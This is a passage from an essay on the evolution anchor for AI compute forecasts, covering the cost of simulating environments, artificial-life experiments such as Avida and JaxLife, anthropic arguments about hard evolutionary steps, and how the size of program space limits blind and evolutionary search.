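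| Simulated environment | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds | Compared with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft machine | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Negligible |
| Sempere's weather supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 FLOP | Negligible |
| One Minecraft machine per 25 square metres of the Earth | 10^25 | 10^41 FLOP | Equal |
| One Minecraft machine per animal | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 FLOP | 5 × 10^7 times larger |
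| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^44 | 10^60 FLOP | 10^19 times larger |

The computation needed for the environment therefore depends on how many animals can share a machine. The environment would double Cotra's total only if it used as much computation as all the nervous systems, or 10^25 FLOP/s. That is enough to run 2 × 10^13 Minecraft machines, one for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. About fifty million worms would share each machine, and each worm's surroundings would get 10^4 FLOP/s, the same as its nervous system.

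This budget could be enough for a worm, because an animal with about 300 neurons can't take in much detail. If the computer updates the worm's surroundings ten times a second, it has 1,000 operations per update to work out what the worm touches and smells and where it moves. That is tight, and it doesn't include the work of passing data between machines whenever an animal or a current of water moves from one machine's part of the simulation to another's.

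Simulating the environment adds little computation when the brains are large. A human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does 2,000 times as much computation as a machine running Minecraft, so giving every simulated person a private world would add only 0.05 per cent. The environment could account for most of the computation only while the candidates are simple, and simple candidates may not need a world as elaborate as Minecraft.

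Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. One idea was to simulate only as much detail as our ancestors with the sharpest senses could perceive. But that would leave out microbes and other organisms that our ancestors couldn't see but that affected which of them survived. They also concluded that shrinking the world and its population to whatever seems sufficient would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was to base the estimate on what evolution used rather than on a guess about what it might have needed.

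Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The Earth's energy supply therefore doesn't limit how much computation it would take to simulate the Earth, so Erdil's energy limit of 10^45 FLOP may be too low.

### How much detail is enough?

The figure of 10^60 FLOP for simulating every atom depends on assumptions in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The essay includes the heart and the outside world as well as the brain, and it models molecules because DNA is what evolves. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, and multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. Simulating each atom takes one operation per second for 10^16 seconds.

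Most of these inputs are close to arbitrary. The essay gives no reason for the factor of 10^6, and the resulting 10^44 atoms are too few to include the sea, since the oceans contain about 10^47. One operation per atom per second is also far too low, as the essay concedes, because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. Chemists usually simulate molecules in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At even one operation per atom per step, the total would be 10^75 FLOP. The total would be lower if some atoms could be left out, and Ahuja and Schmidt doubt that every atom in every human body was relevant to the evolution of intelligence. The essay leaves open whether the right level of detail is the molecule, the cell or something smaller than an atom, and the choice changes the answer by many orders of magnitude.

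Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. They expect that a designer could test a candidate program with far fewer operations than simulating a brain for a natural lifespan would take. AI programs already work in very abstract settings, such as theorem-proving and simple game tournaments, which take very little computation to simulate. An artificial environment could also reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving directly, whereas much of natural selection rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

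This reply is persuasive against the molecular estimate. No one has shown that reasoning depends on the chemistry of seawater, and the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it does. The reply is less persuasive as a reason to expect tests that need little compute, because Shulman and Bostrom give no example of an abstract environment that leads from trivial programs to general intelligence. A theorem-proving test takes little compute to run, but nearly every random program will score zero on it, which leaves almost no differences for selection to act on.

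Shulman and Bostrom argue against testing candidates in robot bodies in the real world to avoid the cost of simulation. The robots would be expensive, and any large enough to see with the naked eye would have to operate in real time. Shulman and Bostrom think repeating the important steps of evolution that way might take millions of years. A simulation could take less time if the computer could run the brains and their surroundings faster than real time.

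Yampolskiy argues that suitable environments already exist, so a poor environment does not explain why nobody has evolved substantial software. He says that the internet is complex enough for self-modifying computer viruses to survive in it, and that online virtual worlds such as Second Life closely approximate the real world and are more complex than the early Earth.

The comparison with the early Earth is doubtful. Detail in an environment helps a search only where it affects which programs reproduce. A program evolving in Second Life can use only the interactions that the software supports, however rich the world looks to a person. It can't eat the trees or make a body out of them, whereas molecules on the early Earth could combine in ways that nobody had to program. The internet offers more to work with, but little of what happens there would give a slightly cleverer random program more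 offspring than its neighbour.

### What has evolved in artificial worlds

Artificial life researchers build simulated worlds where programs survive and reproduce. Living in the world is often the only test, because programs that leave more copies become more common without being scored separately. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) names Tierra and Avida as early examples, in which computer programs evolved while competing for limited resources.

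Avida is the most widely used system for such research, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*. Each organism is a list of instructions with its own virtual processor. To reproduce, it must copy itself one instruction at a time into a new region of memory. Mutations arise when copying errors put random instructions into the offspring.

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes the usual setup, in which the experimenter places one organism of 100 instructions on a grid of 60 by 60 squares. About 15 of the instructions copy the organism. The other 85 do nothing at first, but mutations can change them. Each new organism takes one of the eight squares around its parent and kills any organism already there. The organisms that copy themselves fastest therefore take over, and the main way to copy faster is to earn extra computing time.

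A typical run lasts about 10,000 generations. With at most 3,600 organisms alive at once, that is about 36 million lives, compared with the 10^31 animal lives that Cotra's figures imply. Each life also takes little compute, because an organism of 100 instructions can reproduce without a landscape, weather or a body.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, used Avida to study how a complicated ability can arise by mutation and selection. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* explains that the experiment examined the role of selection for intermediate steps in the evolution of a logic function called EQUALS. This function compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they match. To compute it, an Avida organism must carry out many instructions in the right order.

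Populations often evolved complex functions of this kind, but only if selection also favoured the simpler, earlier functions that the complex ones built on. This supports the worry about a theorem-proving test that almost everyone fails. A test for general intelligence would have to reward many lesser abilities along the way, so each evaluation would have to measure them all.

However, designers may not need to know the route in advance. Lenski and colleagues found that no particular intermediate stage was essential. The first organisms to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the original ancestor by many, and many of those earlier mutations were also crucial. Some mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared, so a search that discards every candidate that scores worse than its parent would cut off some routes to success.

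These results show that evolution can assemble a complex function in a world with no physics or chemistry. But EQUALS is a tiny function, and the experimenters knew which simpler functions to reward, which nobody knows for general intelligence.

### Does more computation produce more complexity?

*JaxLife* describes a much richer world. Lu and colleagues left out chemistry, realistic physics and the evolution of bodies because they assumed that agents could evolve reasoning without first evolving basic perception and movement. Each agent has a neural network with a memory. Agents move around a landscape, eat, send messages and alter the ground. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, and its offspring gets a copy of its network with small random changes. If all the agents die, the program starts a new population with random networks.

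The landscape also contains robots that agents can program by sending them messages. Lu and colleagues proved that, in an unlimited world, these robots could carry out any computation. They arranged the robots by hand for the proof, so it doesn't show that agents will evolve to use them for computation.

Lu and colleagues ran the simulation for 65,536 (2^16) timesteps on one Nvidia A100, a processor designed for AI. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began to modify the ground so that it produced more food, and they formed a diagonal band that they travelled along. The robots moved along the same band and helped with food production. Energy use rose sharply while the band lasted and declined after it collapsed. The agents also became more sensitive to each other's messages over time, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents could influence one another.

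Lu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 32 to 256 to see how the results changed with computation. No meaningful patterns appeared with too few agents, while larger populations produced large-scale patterns such as diagonal stripes. Energy use per agent, which they treat as a rough sign of technological progress, stayed fairly constant in all runs with fewer than 256 agents. With 256, it went through booms and crashes as the agents exhausted their main source of food. Communication was weaker in this largest population, where the agents' sensitivity to messages stayed close to zero.

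Complexity did not grow steadily with computation in these runs. New behaviour appeared as the population grew, but some of it later disappeared, and the measures of progress levelled off or fluctuated. Lu and colleagues think longer and larger runs are worth trying, but warn that results can vary greatly with the starting conditions.

Yampolskiy is less hopeful. He argues that if evolutionary programs kept producing interesting results, scientists would leave them running indefinitely, and in 2018 he found no one doing so. He concludes that their output soon stops improving. His evidence is indirect, because researchers also stop experiments when they run out of money or have enough data for a paper. One claimed exception is Geb, a simulation that researchers have described as the first to pass a statistical test for open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptations.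 Lu and colleagues still class Geb, along with Tierra and Avida, as relatively simple.

None of these experiments comes near the scale of natural evolution. Going from 32 to 256 agents is only an eightfold increase. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on neural-network arithmetic, so a month at full speed would come to less than 10^21 FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. We can't infer from a plateau at this scale whether a search as large as the anchor would level off too. The plateau does show that adding computation to a given world may not be enough, because a world with one food source and a few useful tricks can stop rewarding new behavior once agents have learned those tricks.

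Hannun regards a drive towards greater complexity as one of the main things missing from artificial evolution, and lists several explanations for it in nature. One is an arms race, in which predators and prey keep making survival harder for each other. Another is that organisms create new ways of living for other organisms. The Avida study of coevolution mentioned above supports the arms race explanation, since it found that species evolving in response to each other developed more complex traits. Making candidates compete with one another could solve part of the testing problem, because the test would get harder as they improved without anyone having to write harder questions. But the competition can still reward something other than intelligence, such as faster copying or better camouflage.

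Even if candidates are left to compete, a separate test is still needed, because someone has to notice if intelligence appears. Hannun points out that this is difficult in a large simulation, where intelligence might take an unfamiliar form. Simple measures of information don't help much, because pure disorder scores highest on them. Other measures separate complexity from randomness, but they are hard to compute. The simulation's most promising inhabitants might still need long and varied testing, which would take up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP per inhabitant if they learn as slowly as people do.

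## Does Earth's single success make the task look too easy?

The evolution anchor counts the computation on the one planet where we know the search succeeded, but a second search of the same size might fail. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces it.

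In both scenarios, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect bats and dolphins to have it, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. But we would find intelligence on our own planet however hard it was to evolve.

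The scenarios imply very different running times, because the expected number of runs is 1/p, where p is the chance that one run succeeds. Under Non-hard Intelligence, p is above one half, so the search needs fewer than two runs on average and the total stays near 10^41 FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, it needs 10^1000 runs on average, and if each uses as much computation as the Earth's animals did, the total is 10^1041 FLOP, which is more than any conceivable computer could supply.

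### What our own existence tells us

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. Suppose you are one of these people, you know all this, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. Is the coin more likely to have landed heads or tails?

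Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, whereas only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails. Your room number therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, SIA makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, which makes them even.

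SIA overwhelmingly favours Non-hard Intelligence, under which there would be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as under Hard Intelligence. Even biological evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable would not come close to reversing this. But SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because we arrived late in the Earth's history and see no aliens, and both facts would be surprising if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so one run might not be enough.

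SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives any initial probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Erdil says in the discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that he doesn't think SIA is justifiable. Basing a running time on SIA would be unwise, because it settles the matter almost regardless of what biologists discover.

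Under SSA, the answer depends more on the evidence. If the reference class is intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither scenario. Other facts about the Earth can still be informative. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. For intelligence, the most useful facts of this kind are when the main transitions happened and which abilities evolved outside our own ancestry.

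### What the timing shows

Evolution took about four fifths of the Earth's habitable lifetime to produce people. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this suggests we were lucky. He saw no direct connection between the processes that set the pace of evolution and those that determine how long the sun lasts. The typical time needed to evolve intelligence could therefore be far shorter or far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime, and it would be a coincidence if the two were close. If it were far shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter thought it most plausible that the typical time is far longer, in which case most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to do so late, as the Earth did.

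He explained the delay with what he called hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose such a step happens at a constant rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ. If the planet stays habitable for a time T, much shorter than that wait, the chance that the step happens is about λT. When n steps must happen in a fixed order, their chances multiply. We must also divide by n!, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, because n events scattered at random fall in the required order only once in n! times:

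P ≈ T^n × (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) / n!

If a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and needs five hard steps, each with an average wait of 55 billion years, then λT is 0.1 for each step and P is 0.1^5 / 120, or about 8 × 10^-8. About one such planet in 12 million would succeed. If the planet stayed habitable for twice as long, its chance would be about 32 times (2^5) as high.

On the planets that succeed, the five steps divide the 5.5 billion years into six gaps that average 0.92 billion years each. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the average time of the last of n steps as n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. For five steps, that is 4.6 billion years, and the Earth took about 4.5 billion.

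We can learn almost nothing from the spacing about how hard the steps were. If one of the five took a thousand times longer on average, only one planet in 12 billion would succeed, but the average gap on successful planets would still be about 0.92 billion years. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with five locks that someone must open by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about people who succeed. The locks' expected times range from 0.01 to 100 hours. In his example of a success, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, although their expected times were 1, 10 and 100 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt.

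Hanson and colleagues' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that scientists introduced the same model in 1953 to describe how cancer develops. Observations of cancer have confirmed the power law in T, and researchers sometimes use it to infer how many rare mutations a tumour needs. This is good support for the mathematics, but it comes from comparing many patients, and biologists have only one planet to study.

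Timing is better evidence of the number of hard steps. If there are n hard steps, the chance of finishing them by a given time grows with the nth power of that time, so the share of successful planets that finish within the first 80 per cent of their habitable period is 0.8^n. Hanson assumes that the Earth had 1.1 billion habitable years left when people appeared, about 20 per cent of the total. The table applies the formula to a habitable period of 5.5 billion years.

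| Number of hard steps | Average gap on successful planets | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 51% |
| 5 | 0.92 billion years | 33% |
| 7 | 0.69 billion years | 21% |
| 20 | 0.26 billion years | 1% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom use the 21 per cent figure to argue that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. An event with a 21 per cent chance is hardly surprising, so the argument is weak against eight or nine steps, but it is much stronger against dozens or hundreds. It therefore counts against the idea that luck sped up our ancestors' evolution at every stage, but it doesn't limit how improbable one or two steps could have been.

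Some kinds of bad luck can't be detected from the timing of evolution on Earth. Hanson and colleagues allow for "try-once" steps, which either succeed immediately or never do, such as whether a planet starts with suitable conditions. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar possibility within evolution. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets, but whichever design comes first takes over, and few of those designs can develop into human-level brains. Most planets would then reach a dead end, while the successful ones would follow the same timetable as if dead ends didn't exist.

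### Birds, octopuses and elephants

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently develop similar abilities. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. They remember, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our lineage about 100 million years ago, and one review suggests that their abilities are comparable to those of non-human great apes.

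Animals such as crows and octopuses are not our ancestors, so the selection effect gives us no reason to expect them to be clever. If getting from a worm's brain to a crow's had required extraordinary luck, our own lineage must have had that luck, or we wouldn't exist, but the lineages of crows and octopuses probably wouldn't have had it too. Their abilities are therefore good evidence that a planet with worm-like animals is likely to produce fairly intelligent ones.

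The evidence is weaker on either side of that range. On the earlier side, all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. That ancestor could also have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which look very different in people, octopuses and flies but all use proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. A designer could give a program simulated neurons from the start, but couldn't supply a crucial feature of early brains that nobody has identified.

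The lack of a second species at the human level is only limited evidence that the level is hard to reach, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. People have become the dominant tool users and driven many species extinct, and they may have helped to eliminate the Neanderthals. But nothing shows that crow or octopus intelligence can be extended to the human level. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can easily adapt their methods to other tasks, and an octopus's brain may be similarly limited.

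Shulman therefore leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, going from clever animals to people may be a hard step, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. In the last two cases, a program search that starts with simple artificial neurons could need far more than 10^41 FLOP.

### Perhaps there were no hard steps

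*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether any of the transitions was hard. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These appear to fit Carter's model well. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion in the example above. The longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest.

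Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why each success appears unique. One is that the evidence for earlier successes may have vanished. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the structures used for photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, but then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. We would probably never have learned of them if they had lived and died out a billion years ago.

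The first success may also have blocked later ones. The first organisms to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals could perfect the chemistry. Early life may have removed the conditions it needed to begin, since oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life arose. In either case, the fact that a step happened only once would not imply that it was improbable.

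Mills and colleagues argue that humans could not have evolved until conditions on Earth allowed it. The altitude of the highest permanent settlements suggests that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. Oxygen did not reliably reach near-modern levels until 400 to 420 million years ago, about 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history so far. Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but the slow rise in oxygen is one.

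If Mills and colleagues are right, one run the size of Earth's might well be enough, or even more than enough, because a computer search would not have to wait a billion years for oxygen. But they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They show that the known steps could have been probable, not that they were. A lack of oxygen explains why people could not have appeared two billion years ago, but animals have had enough oxygen for about 400 million years, and only one surviving lineage has produced human-level intelligence.

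Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out that if some steps include a built-in delay, such as the time oxygen takes to accumulate, less time remains for hard steps, which lowers the limit on how many there could have been. The oxygen explanation therefore strengthens the case against many hard steps, even for someone who still believes in a few.

Later papers acknowledge the criticism but don't settle it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper about the absence of visible aliens, says the criticism has blunted the impact of Hanson's work on the subject. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also discusses the alternative, but its title points to the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to the two hard steps Carter first suggested, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Observations may eventually help. Mills and colleagues expect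 astronomers to find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps. That would be evidence about photosynthesis, but not much evidence about brains.

### How large should the correction be?

Erdil combines the hard-steps model with Hanson's estimate of how rare aliens are. Hanson studies "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space and visibly change what they occupy. Erdil assumes they originate about a billion light years apart. A cube of space that wide contains around 10^20 planets. If one of them produces such a civilisation in roughly 10 billion years, the chance per planet is about 10^-20.

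A commenter on Erdil's post observed that one long run is much more useful than many separate runs, because it keeps the steps it has completed instead of starting over. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the length of the run and n is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, a run 100 times longer is 100^10, or 10^20, times more likely to succeed, which raises the chance from 10^-20 to roughly even odds. The evolution anchor then rises from 10^41 to only 10^43 FLOP, compared with 10^61 FLOP for repeating the Earth's search 10^20 times.

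Erdil's correction is about 20/n orders of magnitude, where n is the number of steps. It is 1.7 for twelve steps, 3.3 for six, 6.7 for three and 20 for one. The correction shrinks with more steps because the same total improbability is divided among them, which makes each step easier. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson's best estimate is about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They summarise Erdil's correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, which puts the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

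Erdil's formula leaves out some smaller terms, but including them makes little difference if the steps are equally hard. For six steps and a total chance of 10^-20, each step would take about 720 habitable periods on average, and all six together would take about 4,300. Erdil's formula gives about 2,200.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters much more. If five of the six steps have average waits of only ten habitable periods each, the sixth must have an average wait of more than 10^12 periods to keep the total chance at 10^-20. The correction is then 12 orders of magnitude, which raises the anchor to 10^53 FLOP. As Hanson's locks show, we can't tell this case from the equal one by the timing of events on Earth. Because the formula assumes equal difficulty, it gives the smallest correction for a given number of steps, so six orders of magnitude is not a safe upper limit.

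The case for no correction rests on how recently people evolved. Erdil argues that the change from apes to humans was far too quick to be a hard step, because hard steps on successful planets should be hundreds of millions of years apart. If everything that makes intelligence general appeared in the past 10 million years, the luck came earlier and a programmer doesn't need to repeat it. He estimates that the change from apes to humans could be a typical hard step only if there were about 100 hard steps in total, which is very unlikely given the table above.

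Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious, and allow for one hard step in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Whether that step looks easy depends on when it became possible. If only apes could take it, they took it remarkably fast, which is a reason to think it was easy. But if any animal with a good enough brain could have taken it, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened, so its recent date isn't evidence that it was easy.

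A search from scratch also has to evolve the equivalent of an ape's brain before it can improve on one. The correction is therefore zero only if luck played no part in any of brain evolution, not just in the last few million years. A programmer can skip the origin of life and photosynthesis, but skipping most of the hard steps may not help much. If five of six equally hard steps came before nervous systems, the remaining one would still take 720 habitable periods on average.

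The figure of 10^-20 depends on Hanson's model of aliens as well as on hard steps, and it covers the whole path from a lifeless planet to an expanding civilisation. Nobody has estimated the chance for brains alone. A long run helps only if the search can keep making progress. If most runs settle early on a kind of program that can't develop further, the programmer has to start again, and the computation has to be multiplied by the full 1/p. If one run in a thousand avoided such a dead end, and each run used as much computation as the evolution anchor, the search would need about 10^44 FLOP on average.

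## How large is the space of programs, and how fast can selection search it?

Whether a run keeps improving or gets stuck depends on which programs it can reach and how they score. A program is a string of bits, and there are 2^L strings of L bits, so every extra bit doubles the number of programs. If each of the 10^41 operations in the evolution anchor could test a different program, a search could try every string of about 136 bits, because 2^136 is roughly 10^41. 136 bits is 17 bytes, enough for 17 characters of plain text.

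A real test takes more than one operation. If each of the anchor's 10^31 animal lives tested one program, the search would cover only programs of about 103 bits, or 13 bytes. Ten times as much computation would add only 3.3 bits. Even with the 10^60 FLOP estimated for simulating every atom, and one operation per test, the search would cover programs of no more than 25 bytes.

### How long would the program be?

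Nobody knows the length of the shortest generally intelligent program, but there are a few rough estimates. Turing wrote in 1950 that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits of storage to play his imitation game, in which it has to pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty people could write that much in fifty years.

The human genome gives another estimate, since it is the inherited part of a design that works. It has about 3.1 billion bases, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of it seems to do nothing. Chris Rands and colleagues compared the genomes of mammals in 2014 and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2 per cent of ours, or 5 × 10^8 bits. Protein-coding sequences make up little more than 1 per cent of the genome.

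Most functional DNA is also used outside the brain. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) estimates the genetic information expressed in the brain at around 100 kilobytes, or 8 × 10^5 bits.

| Estimate | Length in bits | Possible programs of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's figure for the brain | 8 × 10^5 | 10^240,000 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 7 × 10^7 | 10^(2 × 10^7) |
| DNA that selection preserves | 5 × 10^8 | 10^(1.5 × 10^8) |
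| Turing's guess | 10^9 | 10^(3 × 10^8) |
| Whole human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 10^(2 × 10^9) |

The genome figures leave out the cell that reads the DNA and the chemistry that folds proteins into shape, and a program would need some replacement for both. They also leave out what a person learns, such as language or arithmetic. The genome describes something like Turing's child machine, and recording the adult would take far more bits. But many bases could change without harm, so counting 2 bits for each of these exaggerates how much of the sequence evolution had to get right.

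A program's length also depends on the programming language. In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Stimpson (2011) evolved programs that sort lists of numbers, using several sets of instructions. A standard sorting method takes 3 statements in the most powerful set and 12 in the simplest. With two variables available, evolution took 144 times as many generations to find a working program with the simplest set as with the most powerful. A designer who supplies more powerful instructions can therefore shorten the search much more than the difference in program length suggests.

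These uncertainties don't rescue exhaustive search. Even if a learner needed only 10,000 bits, there would be about 10^3010 programs of that length.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to try every program without knowing in advance how long the right one is or how long it needs to run. In phase k, the search runs every program of up to k bits. A program of L bits gets 2^(k − L) steps, so each extra bit halves the number of steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program runs for 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program for one. The search stops when a program produces an answer that passes a test.

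If a program of L bits solves the problem and takes t steps, including the time to check its answer, Levin's search finds it in about 2^L × t steps. For any problem whose answers a computer can check, the search is at most a constant factor slower than the best possible method. That constant is 2^L, so the search is hopeless for long programs. If checking a program means simulating a 20-year childhood, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the evolution anchor has enough compute to find programs of up to 57 bits, or about 7 bytes. Finding a program of Worden's 8 × 10^5 bits would take 10^240,000 such childhoods.

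Levin's search doesn't use the results of failed programs to choose what to try next. It treats a program that gets 99 per cent of the answers right the same as one that prints nonsense, and it can't do better because it makes no assumptions about how programs resemble each other. An evolutionary search can improve on it only if some failures are informative.

### How many programs would work?

Many different programs do the same thing, so the search doesn't have to find one particular string, as the calculations so far also assume. A programmer can rename the variables, change the order of some steps or add instructions that have no effect. In *Foundations of Genetic Programming* (2002), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that once programs exceed a certain length, the fraction of them that perform a given task hardly changes. Adding a bit then doubles the number of solutions along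 with the number of programs. Blind sampling takes about 1/D trials on average, where D is the fraction of programs that work, whatever the size of the space.

Stimpson estimated the fraction of programs that can sort by generating random programs and counting the ones that worked. Among programs with 30 statements, two variables and the simplest instructions, about 1 in 31 million could sort. Each statement can be any of six types, so there are at least 6^30, or 2 × 10^23, such programs. At that rate, more than 10^15 of them can sort.

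Stimpson also recorded how many generations evolution took. Multiplying that number by the population size gives the number of programs evolution tested, which we can compare with the number random sampling would need to test for a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Share of random programs that work | Programs tested by evolution (median) | Programs needed by random sampling (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
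| Sorting, powerful instructions, 2 variables | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Sorting, powerful instructions, 20 variables | 1 in 470,000 | 210,000 | 330,000 |
| Sorting, simple instructions, 3 variables | 1 in 54 million | 1.1 million | 37 million |
| Parity of 5 bits | 1 in 51,000 | 36,000 | 35,000 |

Evolution was about nine times slower than picking programs at random on the easiest sorting task, but about 35 times faster on the hardest. Selection became advantageous as solutions became rarer, at least for sorting. It gave no advantage on parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of the inputs are 1.

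For sorting, Stimpson found that the number of generations grew slightly faster than 1/√D as he added variables. If this rule held at any scale, selection would let a search find solutions that take roughly twice as many bits to specify. With the constants from his sorting experiments, 10^31 evaluations would find solutions as rare as 1 in 2^190, compared with 1 in 2^103 for blind sampling. Even with selection, then, the search could find only solutions that take up to 190 bits, or about 24 bytes, to specify.

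The 1/√D rule doesn't always hold. Stimpson also evolved lists of ten numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, and scored them by how many of the ten had reached 1,000. Only 1 list in 10^30 is perfect, yet evolution typically found it in about 143,000 generations, while the rule would predict about 10^15. The search was much faster because it could improve each number separately and keep the ones it already had right.

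Nobody has measured D for general intelligence. If a language lets programs end early and ignore whatever follows, at least 1 in 2^L long programs begins with the shortest working program, where L is that program's length in bits. This lower bound is tiny when L is in the hundreds of thousands. In experiments with logic circuits, *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) found that a few behaviours account for most possible circuits, and that complex behaviours are rare and hard for evolution to discover.

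### The same space with three different scores

Computer scientists have proved how the number of evaluations a search needs depends on the scoring. Many of their proofs concern a simple algorithm called the (1+1) EA, which keeps one string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. The three problems below all have 2^n possible strings and a single perfect one. They differ only in how the other strings are scored.

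In OneMax, the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits. If k bits are still wrong, the chance of correcting one of them without disturbing the rest is about k/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait is about en/k steps. The waits from k = n down to k = 1 add up to roughly en ln n steps. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) gives a more exact figure, en ln n − 1.89n, which is slightly lower because a random string starts with about half its bits right.

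In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so a bit adds nothing to the score until every bit before it is a one. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) gives a running time proportional to n². The exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) puts the constant at about 0.86. The best fixed mutation rate, about 1.59/n, only lowers it to 0.77.

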